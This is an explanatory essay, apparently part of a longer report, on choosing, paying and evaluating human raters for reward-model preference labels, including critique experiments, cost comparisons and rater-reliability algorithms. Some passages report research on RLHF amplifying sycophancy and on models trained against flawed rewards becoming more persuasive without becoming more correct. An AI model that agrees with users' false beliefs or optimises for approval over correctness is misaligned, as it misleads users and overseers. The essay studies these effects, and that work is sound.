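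A labelling project could separate the influence of argument, deference and courtesy by assigning raters at random to three groups. The first would see another rater's reasons without the label, the second would see the label without the reasons, and the third would receive only a polite request to reconsider. The third group would show how often raters switch out of courtesy or inconsistency. Changes beyond that rate would be due to deference in the second group and mostly to the argument in the first.

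### Rating the argument, not the conclusion

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people can agree on whether an argument is good without agreeing on its conclusion. The dataset contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including strength, how central its target is to the text, and overall quality.

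One of the texts is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Bertie ought to marry Madeline, because Aunt Dahlia believes that he ought to and all of her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what somebody believes, and three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0 to 0.05. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. The same experts gave this critique 0.95 to 1. Both critiques begin with the same sentence, so a reader who judged them by style would have trouble telling them apart.

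When experts give a critique widely different scores, they discuss it, and anyone who had overlooked something can add a new score. The original score stays in the dataset. To see how much discussion changes scores, four experts scored the same 52 critiques separately, and two others scored some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings and were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

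The initial scores were a fairly good guide to the final ones. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between sets of scores as a weighted average of the differences on the various scales. Each expert's initial scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their final scores were 0.06 to 0.07 away. Experts' rankings of critiques of the same text changed even less. On a measure of ranking error that gives more weight to larger gaps, their initial scores had errors of 0.007 to 0.024, compared with about 0.17 for random rankings of the full dataset. Since preference labels usually record only the order, this suggests discussion would leave most clear choices unchanged, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

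Some of the movement in scores may not have required discussion. Before the meetings, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own scores, with AI ratings available for comparison. Her scores' distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, and she felt that rechecking had helped much more than the AI ratings. However, the average isn't an answer key, and her own scores contributed to it, which makes this comparison look better than it should.

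### Which disagreements discussion can resolve

Most of the large disagreements among these experts came from different readings of a text or different ideas about how much detail a critique needs. Disagreements about correctness often arose because someone had misjudged the share of correct claims, and these were easy to settle. Discussion reduced nearly all large disagreements to 0.3 or less, including some between experts who held opposite views on the conclusion itself. Three remained large. In one, each side still found the other's interpretation implausible. The second was about how intuitively compelling an example was, and the third was about whether the text had already allowed for the objection.

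*Judgment Sieve* is a procedure meant to identify the source of disagreement before choosing how to reduce it. Chen and Zhang (2023) tested it on ratings of word similarity and of toxic comments. If individual raters are unsure about an item, they receive more context. If they are sure but disagree, a group deliberates and writes new guidelines. Among the 10% of items with the most individual uncertainty, context reduced that uncertainty by 21% for word similarity and 26% for toxicity. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for word similarity and 11% for toxicity. Some of these reductions may be regression to the mean, since the items were chosen for their extreme scores.

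Giving context for every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2% and 3.5%. A critique that supplies missing facts may therefore leave raters more divided, perhaps because they now understand what they disagree about, and it could still have been useful. We should be more suspicious when raters agree after discussing a matter of taste in which nobody had overlooked anything, because conformity is then a likely explanation.

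### Substitute tests and their weaknesses

Without an answer key, a project can still check whether revisions have the properties expected of good ones. The simplest check is to show raters the same pair again after a delay, without the critique. A rater who switched out of politeness or on a passing impression may well switch back. The project should also show some uncriticised pairs again as a control.

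A revised label can also last for bad reasons. The rater may remember the earlier answer or still believe a false claim. Wu cites research in which people who had been misled about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices. Raters can even be consistent because they give everything a similar score. A rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters of harm gave scores about 13 points higher on average.

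Another test is whether irrelevant changes to a critique affect how raters revise. A project could show one random group a plain objection and another group the same one at twice the length or in a more confident tone. If one version changes more labels, raters are responding to style. But raters who ignore every critique would pass this test, as would raters who always give way. It also isn't always obvious which changes are irrelevant. A pharmacist's signature on a critique shouldn't matter to a rater who can check the dose, but it is useful information for one who can't.

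A project can test whether raters respond to the strength of a critique by showing one group a strong critique of an answer and another group a weak one. The first group should switch more often, so raters who never switch and raters who always switch both fail. The measure of strength has to account for relevance, because a critique that points out a spelling mistake may be unanswerable but unimportant. When Cooper and colleagues compare AI ratings with those of experts, they multiply strength by centrality. A critique that scores 0.9 for strength and 0.1 for centrality gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.48. However, somebody has to rate the critiques first, so the project still needs an answer key, but for arguments rather than conclusions. If the people who write that key overrate eloquent critiques, raters can pass by doing the same.

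A project could also show the rater the best case for each answer and ask for a fresh choice. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment abandoned far fewer right answers when they heard both sides, so a revision deserves more trust if the rater keeps it after reading the opposing case. Asking raters whether they stand by their revision would be a weaker test, given how readily Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made. Showing both cases works only if they are about equally well argued. Raters may also favour whichever case they read last, so half of them should read the two in the opposite order.

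The experiment with the frozen chart offers a way to test a whole pool of raters. One random group would label pairs, read critiques and revise, while another would read the critiques before labelling anything. If the groups' final labels differ on average, making a first choice affected how raters responded to the critiques. If the labels match, raters aren't sticking to their first choices, but misleading critiques may have influenced both groups equally.

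A project can check how informative these tests are by first running them on pairs that have gold labels. If raters who respond to strong critiques and keep their revised labels also have a high b and a low h, the tests deserve some trust on other pairs. This assumes that people handle arguments about tone or morality much as they handle arguments about doses, and gold labels can't confirm that.

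## How should a rater pool for reward modelling be chosen and paid?

How much a project should spend on better revisions depends on how labelling errors affect the reward model. Random errors mostly weaken the signal. Systematic errors, such as those caused by a persuasive critic, change what the model learns, and buying more labels of the same kind doesn't correct them.

### Random errors and patterned errors

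Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but a random 20% of labels are reversed. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap equals the log-odds of winning, so it shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B, as it would at any random error rate below 50%.

Experiments roughly match this arithmetic. Wu found that reversing 16% of labels halved the average score gap for a reward model with 86 million parameters, while a model with two billion needed 33% reversed for the same effect. Wu also used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, yet the model's scores for them kept rising as the number of answers grew. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half the training labels arbitrary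 lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 75.7%. An arbitrary label is right half the time, so this is equivalent to reversing about a quarter of the labels.

Suppose one answer in each pair is sound, the other is persuasive but wrong, and raters choose the sound one 70% of the time. A critic then attacks the sound answer in every pair, and half the raters who had chosen it abandon it, about the same share as in the COVID-19 experiment when a consultant opposed a right answer. Raters now choose the sound answer in only 35% of comparisons, and the score gap falls from +0.85 to −0.62. Collecting ten times as many labels would not correct the reward model's ranking, because it would only make the estimate of this negative gap more precise.

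Training the language model then magnifies the mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for models that agree with users' false beliefs. Standard RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model gives persuasive wrong answers 20% of the time before training, and these all score 0.62 higher than the sound ones. Their share rises to 32% when β is 1 and to 85% when β is 5. If sound answers had scored higher and random errors had only halved the gap, training would still have moved the model towards sound answers, but more slowly.

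*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that models pick up patterned errors easily because a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, fits many labels at once, so adopting it greatly reduces the training penalty. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the extra persuasiveness in their main experiment.

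A project should therefore consider which labels its raters get wrong as well as how many. A pool with 88% accuracy and scattered mistakes may produce a better reward model than one with 90% accuracy whose mistakes all favour the more eloquent answer.

### Testing a pool before hiring it

A pilot can measure how candidate pools respond to critiques before the project commits to one. The team assembles pairs of answers that resemble the real material and have secure gold labels. It then writes two critiques for each pair, a sound one of the worse answer and a plausible but misleading one of the better answer. Each rater chooses an answer, states a confidence, reads the critique of the answer they chose, and chooses again. Raters who were wrong at first therefore read a sound critique and those who were right read a misleading one, so every pair contributes to either b or h.

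As in any experiment on revision, some extra pairs should come with a supportive critique or no critique, and all pools should judge the same pairs. Raters should also work under the time limit and pay that the project intends to use, because h may be low among well-paid raters with plenty of time but rise if either pay or time is cut. If the team is undecided about pay, it can randomly assign the raters in each pool to one of two pay schemes.

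The number of cases needed to distinguish two harmful revision rates, h₁ and h₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

for each pool. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 10% and 20%, n is 196. Only right first labels count towards h, so a pool with 70% initial accuracy must judge 280 pairs to supply 196 cases, and a pool with 90% accuracy must judge 218.

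The formula assumes independent cases. If each rater supplies m cases and the correlation between those cases is ρ, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 cases per rater and a correlation of 0.1, each pool needs about 570 cases from 29 raters. With five cases per rater and the same correlation, it needs about 275 cases from 55 raters.

The beneficial revision rate, b, is harder to measure for good pools because they make few mistakes. Distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 75% takes about 149 wrong first labels per pool, and experts with 90% accuracy would have to judge nearly 1,500 pairs to produce that many. The team can use harder gold pairs or settle for a rough estimate.

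Because b and h also depend on which labels the critic objects to, the team needs to measure its critic's accuracy on the gold pairs too. It can then use that accuracy, the two rates and the pool's initial accuracy to work out whether critiques would meet the break-even condition in that pool. If they wouldn't, the team can still hire the pool and leave out the critiques.

### Four ways to divide the work

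The simplest design gives every pair to a domain expert. It costs the most, and a single expert's judgement can't be treated as ground truth. In the dataset that Jha examined, two screened experts judging the same pair disagreed half the time.

A second design gives every pair to several crowdworkers and shows them quoted evidence without a verdict. This suits labels that depend on facts, and taking a majority vote improves accuracy further. When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw quoted evidence, individuals were right on 75.1% of the sentences the AI was least confident about, and majority votes were right on 84.5%.

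A project can also start with crowdworkers and send a pair to an expert only when the crowdworkers disagree. This saves money but can't catch mistakes that crowdworkers share. In Jha's 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers always agreed, so none of the pairs would have reached an expert, yet the experts preferred the opposite answer in 9.2% of them. Sending experts only the pairs that look close wouldn't solve this either, because across the full dataset, crowdworkers' and experts' labels differed about equally often whether the models being compared were similar in quality or far apart.

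The fourth design lets an AI label the pairs it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Jain and colleagues sampled their fact-checking model 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid samples that gave the most common verdict. People rated the 280 of 1,918 sentences for which this share was 0.62 or less.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
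| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority of unaided raters on the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with a majority of evidence-assisted raters on the 280 | 91.3% |

Both improvements were statistically significant, although people rated only about 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the threshold using the same data they used to measure accuracy, which probably inflates the results slightly. The assisted raters also worked later than the unaided ones and could have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the second improvement.

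A similar approach can work for preference labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled pairs of chatbot answers, and human labels replaced its labels on a selected 6% of the pairs. The resulting reward model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% of pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

All such schemes depend on knowing where the AI is likely to be wrong. If its confidence doesn't match its accuracy, people will spend time on pairs it got right while its mistakes enter the training data uncorrected.

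### A worked example of cost

In this example, whose prices and accuracies are invented, a project needs labels for 10,000 pairs. A crowdworker earns $15 an hour and takes four minutes per pair, so each label costs $1. Crowdworkers' labels are right 75% of the time with quoted evidence. An expert earns $100 an hour and takes six minutes per pair, so each label costs $10, and 90% of experts' labels are right. An AI label costs 10 cents. The AI labels 85% of pairs with high confidence and gets 92% of those right, but it gets only 60% of the rest right. On the low-confidence pairs, an expert is right 85% of the time, and so is a majority vote of five crowdworkers. The example assumes that different people's mistakes are independent.

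| Design | Cost | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker per pair | $10,000 | 75% |
| Three crowdworkers per pair, majority vote | $30,000 | 84% |
| One expert per pair | $100,000 | 90% |
| Two crowdworkers, and an expert if they disagree | $57,500 | 90% |
| AI alone | $1,000 | 87% |
| AI, and an expert if it is unsure | $16,000 | 91% |
| AI, and five crowdworkers if it is unsure | $8,500 | 91% |

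Two crowdworkers agree on 62.5% of pairs and are right on 90% of those, so this design matches the experts' accuracy at little more than half the price. But this result depends on the crowdworkers' mistakes being unrelated. Suppose every crowdworker gets the same tenth of the pairs wrong, while each is still right 75% of the time overall. They then disagree less often, which lowers the cost to $45,000, but accuracy falls to 85%. A team that tracked only its spending would mistake this for an improvement.

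Expert pay affects the total cost most when experts label the most pairs. A label would cost $25 at the $250 an hour that *Multimodal RewardBench* offered. Using experts for every pair would cost $250,000, while using them only when the AI's confidence is low would cost $38,500.

In the cheapest accurate design, 680 of the roughly 905 wrong labels are confident mistakes by the AI that no person sees. These mistakes are also the most likely to follow a pattern. Carefully checking a random sample of 300 pairs that the AI labelled confidently would estimate its error rate on such pairs to within about three percentage points, and reading the errors would show whether they have something in common.

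The same method can compare paying for more time with paying for more people. Five crowdworkers at four minutes each cost $5 a pair, and if each is right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Three crowdworkers at six minutes each cost $4.50, but the extra two minutes would have to raise each person's accuracy to about 80% for their majority to be right as often. If one misleading critique is likely to fool most raters in the same way, extra votes help less than this calculation suggests, and paying for time to check the critique may be better.

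Adding critiques changes which pool is worth paying. In the earlier example, a critic that was right nine times in ten raised the hypothetical experts' accuracy from 90% to 95.4%. Crowdworkers who start at 75% and accept 70% of the same critic's sound objections and 20% of its unsound ones would reach 89%. Using the critic's verdicts alone would give 90%, so paying crowdworkers to read the critiques gains nothing, while paying experts to read them adds more than five points. If reading takes an expert three extra minutes, the project pays $50,000 for 540 additional correct labels, or about $93 each.

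That gain would shrink if the same AI labelled the pairs and wrote the critiques, because its critiques would tend to support its own labelling mistakes.

### Giving the AI judge a critic

A project that lets an AI label most of its pairs could also give the AI judge a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues tested this as a source of reward labels in May 2026, with weaker models judging answers from stronger ones. As the first section described, a critic improved the labels in three of five model pairings compared with open consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer defended it and nobody replied.

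The improvement in those three pairings was large, at 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. On one of the code pairings, replacing the critic with a second defender of the original kind didn't produce the same gain, so the benefit there came from independent criticism rather than just from more computation.

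In the pairings where the critic helped, judges did their own checking in 91–100% of the correct debate verdicts that the team reviewed. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing two things before using such labels: whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Both are also worth testing with human raters in a pilot. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the labels and did not train a model on them. They tested five pairings, all on code or logic puzzles, so the conditions they identified are a plausible hypothesis for other subjects.

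### What to store and what to train on

If raters revise their labels, a project should keep both versions, the rater's confidence in each, the critique, and a pseudonymous rater ID. With both labels, the team can work out how far to trust a revision. The results below are for hypothetical pools that each labelled 1,000 pairs and received an objection to every label.

| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
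|---|---|---|
| Labels changed after the critique | 160 | 375 |
| Changed labels that are right | 44% | 65% |
| Labels kept after the critique | 840 | 625 |
| Kept labels that are right | 96% | 83% |

When one of these experts changes a label, the first label is more likely to be right than the revised one. The project would do better to train on the experts' first labels, or to drop the 160 changed pairs and train on the other 840. Dropping them removes most of the errors but also many of the difficult pairs, from which the reward model may learn the most. For the crowdworkers, the revised label is better.

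A project can also train on probabilities instead of treating every label as certain. If t is the probability that the chosen answer is better, the penalty becomes

−t·ln σ(gap) − (1 − t)·ln(1 − σ(gap))

where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the other's. This penalty is smallest when σ(gap) equals t. For a label that a crowdworker changed, t is 0.65 and the best gap is 0.63. For one that a crowdworker kept, t is 0.83 and the best gap is 1.60. The pilot supplies the initial estimates of t, and stated confidence can refine them, as it can refine votes, if the pilot shows that it tracks accuracy.

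Rater codes let researchers see that a handful of people produced most of the harmful revisions, and also let them study questions that the project didn't anticipate. Jha wanted to compare rater pools in two further datasets but could not, because one was published only as combined scores and the other had only one rater per conversation.

The critiques and the raters' reasons are useful training material too. A reward model that writes a critique before choosing between two answers can reach the right choice for a bad reason, since guessing succeeds half the time. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used human critiques to teach a second model which points a good critique should cover. That model then gave extra reward to correct choices whose critiques covered those points accurately. Across seven benchmarks, the method beat the same models trained on correct choices alone, although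 only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques.

### Learning which raters to trust

Most pairs have no gold label, but a project can still estimate which raters are reliable from their agreement with each other or with the reward model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds a confusion matrix for each rater, which records how often the rater answers "A", "B" or "tie" when each of these is the true verdict. Nobody knows the true verdicts, so the method alternates between estimating them from the labels, with more weight on reliable raters, and re-estimating each rater's matrix from those verdicts. Finally, it averages each rater's rates of correct answers into one reliability score. *RE-PO* (2025) uses only one number per rater throughout, the average probability that the rater's labels are correct.

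Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn the raters' reliability and the reward model together. Each rater k has a trust value α_k, which can be negative, and the probability that this rater prefers A to B is

σ(α_k × (r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, a rater with a trust value of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, one with a value of 0 chooses at random, and one with a value of −1 chooses A 12% of the time. The last rater's labels are as informative as the first's, because the project can reverse them.

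The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the reward model so that every answer scores zero, and give all raters the same small positive trust value.
2. Take a batch of labelled pairs and calculate the current score gaps.
3. Rescale the trust values so that the largest, ignoring its sign, is 1.
4. Holding trust fixed, adjust the reward model to fit the labels, giving more weight to raters whose trust is far from zero in either direction.
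5. Using the score gaps from step 2, adjust the trust values. Trust rises for raters whose labels agree with the gaps, falls for those who contradict them, and drifts towards zero for those who seem to answer at random.
6. Repeat from step 2 with a new batch.

The data alone can't show which raters are honest, because reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A pool of honest raters plus one who always reverses their answers looks the same as a pool of reversers plus one honest rater, with the true scores reversed. The algorithm starts by trusting all raters equally, so its first updates follow the majority. In simulations with three reliable raters and one reverser, it found the right ranking in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three reversers, it found the wrong ranking in all 200 runs.

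Estimating raters' reliability from their agreement with the majority is a serious limitation where critiques are involved. If a persuasive critique misleads most raters on the same pairs, the method would give less weight to the few who resisted it. Reliability also varies between pairs, as *CleanRM* (2026) and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) both emphasise. *CleanRM* corrects for this with a small set of clean labels, which also gives the reward model some evidence that doesn't depend on the majority.

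### Why one score is not enough

A reliability score, even if perfectly estimated, does not measure how a rater revises. Suppose one rater is right 80% of the time and never changes a label. Another is right 70% of the time at first and, when a critic objects, corrects 80% of their wrong labels and abandons 20% of their right ones. If the critic objects to every label, both raters finish with 80% accuracy and get the same score. The first rater stays at 80% whatever the critic does, but the second reaches 94% if the critic objects only to wrong labels and drops to 56% if it objects only to right ones.

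The score is therefore valid only for the critic in use when the project measured it. A confusion matrix doesn't solve this problem, because it separates labels by which answer was really better, not by whether the rater's first choice was right. A signed trust value doesn't solve it either. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who reversed their labels only some of the time, trust settled near zero or slightly above it. The algorithm gave that rater less weight overall, but a rater who goes wrong only after misleading critiques deserves full weight on the other pairs.

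A better approach is to keep three numbers for each rater: initial accuracy, b and h. The team can estimate them from hidden gold pairs with critiques, but each rater will see only a few, so it should pull individual estimates towards the pool's average. Suppose a rater has abandoned three of ten right labels in a pool that averages 15%. If the team gives the average the weight of 20 cases, it estimates this rater's rate as (3 + 0.15 × 20)/30, or 20%. The team can then use the three numbers to, for example, show critiques only to raters who use them well. None of the methods above does this, and their experiments don't test raters who revise.

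### Whose preferences the pool represents

Selecting raters by their agreement with gold labels can narrow the range of people whose preferences count. Suppose a qualifying test has 15 factual pairs and five about tone, where the answer key reflects the team's own taste, and the pass mark is 80%. A candidate who gets every factual pair right but has the opposite taste in tone scores 75% and fails. The team may intend this if it wants raters to apply its house style. If it wants to learn what its users like, it should test candidates only on pairs with a factual answer, and recruit for taste separately so that the pool resembles the users.

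Even a representative pool can't make one reward model satisfy everybody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the first answer leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time, and giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. They propose a reward model that learns features common to all raters, then learns from a few examples how much weight a particular person gives to each feature.

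In their analysis, some error remains with a fixed number of raters however many labels each one provides, because the sample of people is still small. For a given number of labels, their error bound is lowest when every label comes from a new rater. This conflicts with the case for practised raters, who are more accurate on facts. A project could use a small trained group to label accuracy and a large, changing group to judge matters of taste.

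Domain experts are a doubtful source for the second kind of label. A doctor may prefer an answer with precise terminology that most patients would find hard to follow, and a critique that persuades doctors to prefer it has not corrected anything. Experts also differ in their preferences. In a second dataset that Jha examined, a benchmark's builders and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where the members of each group agreed with one another.

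Such differences can disappear in summary statistics. In both datasets, the two pools ranked six AI models in the same order. But Jha calculates an 86% probability that switching pools would change the order of at least one pair in a ranking of ten models. A reward model trains on individual labels, so the choice of pool may matter even when the ranking stays the same.

Sending pairs to people only when the AI is unsure raises the same concern. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that how a project allocates its human labels determines how accurately the training data represent different groups. An AI can be confident about a pair because most people would agree with it, so the minority who would disagree are never asked about that pair.

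### Will AI judges replace the raters?

AI models can already replace human raters for many factual labels. Jain and colleagues' model was more accurate than a majority of crowdworkers on the full set of sentences (87.7% against 80.6%), and AI models have improved since. The strongest argument for keeping some human raters is that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In Gehrmann's test of whether summaries were supported by their source articles, two leading reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, yet both were less accurate than an older model trained specifically for the task. A panel of such judges would therefore add little independent evidence, even if their agreement looked reassuring.

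The three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Replacing experts with AI judges could therefore unintentionally shift the labels towards crowdworkers' preferences. A larger problem is that the judges reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers appeared in the opposite order, so a project should run every pair in both orders.

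As AI judges improve, people will label a smaller share of pairs, and those pairs will be harder. Jain and colleagues expect gold labels to become more difficult to collect because fewer people will be able to tell when the AI is wrong. This favours spending less on routine labels and more on a small group of experts with enough time to check the AI's high-confidence judgements carefully. For labels of taste, the standard remains the preferences of the people the model is supposed to serve, even if an AI learns to predict them well.
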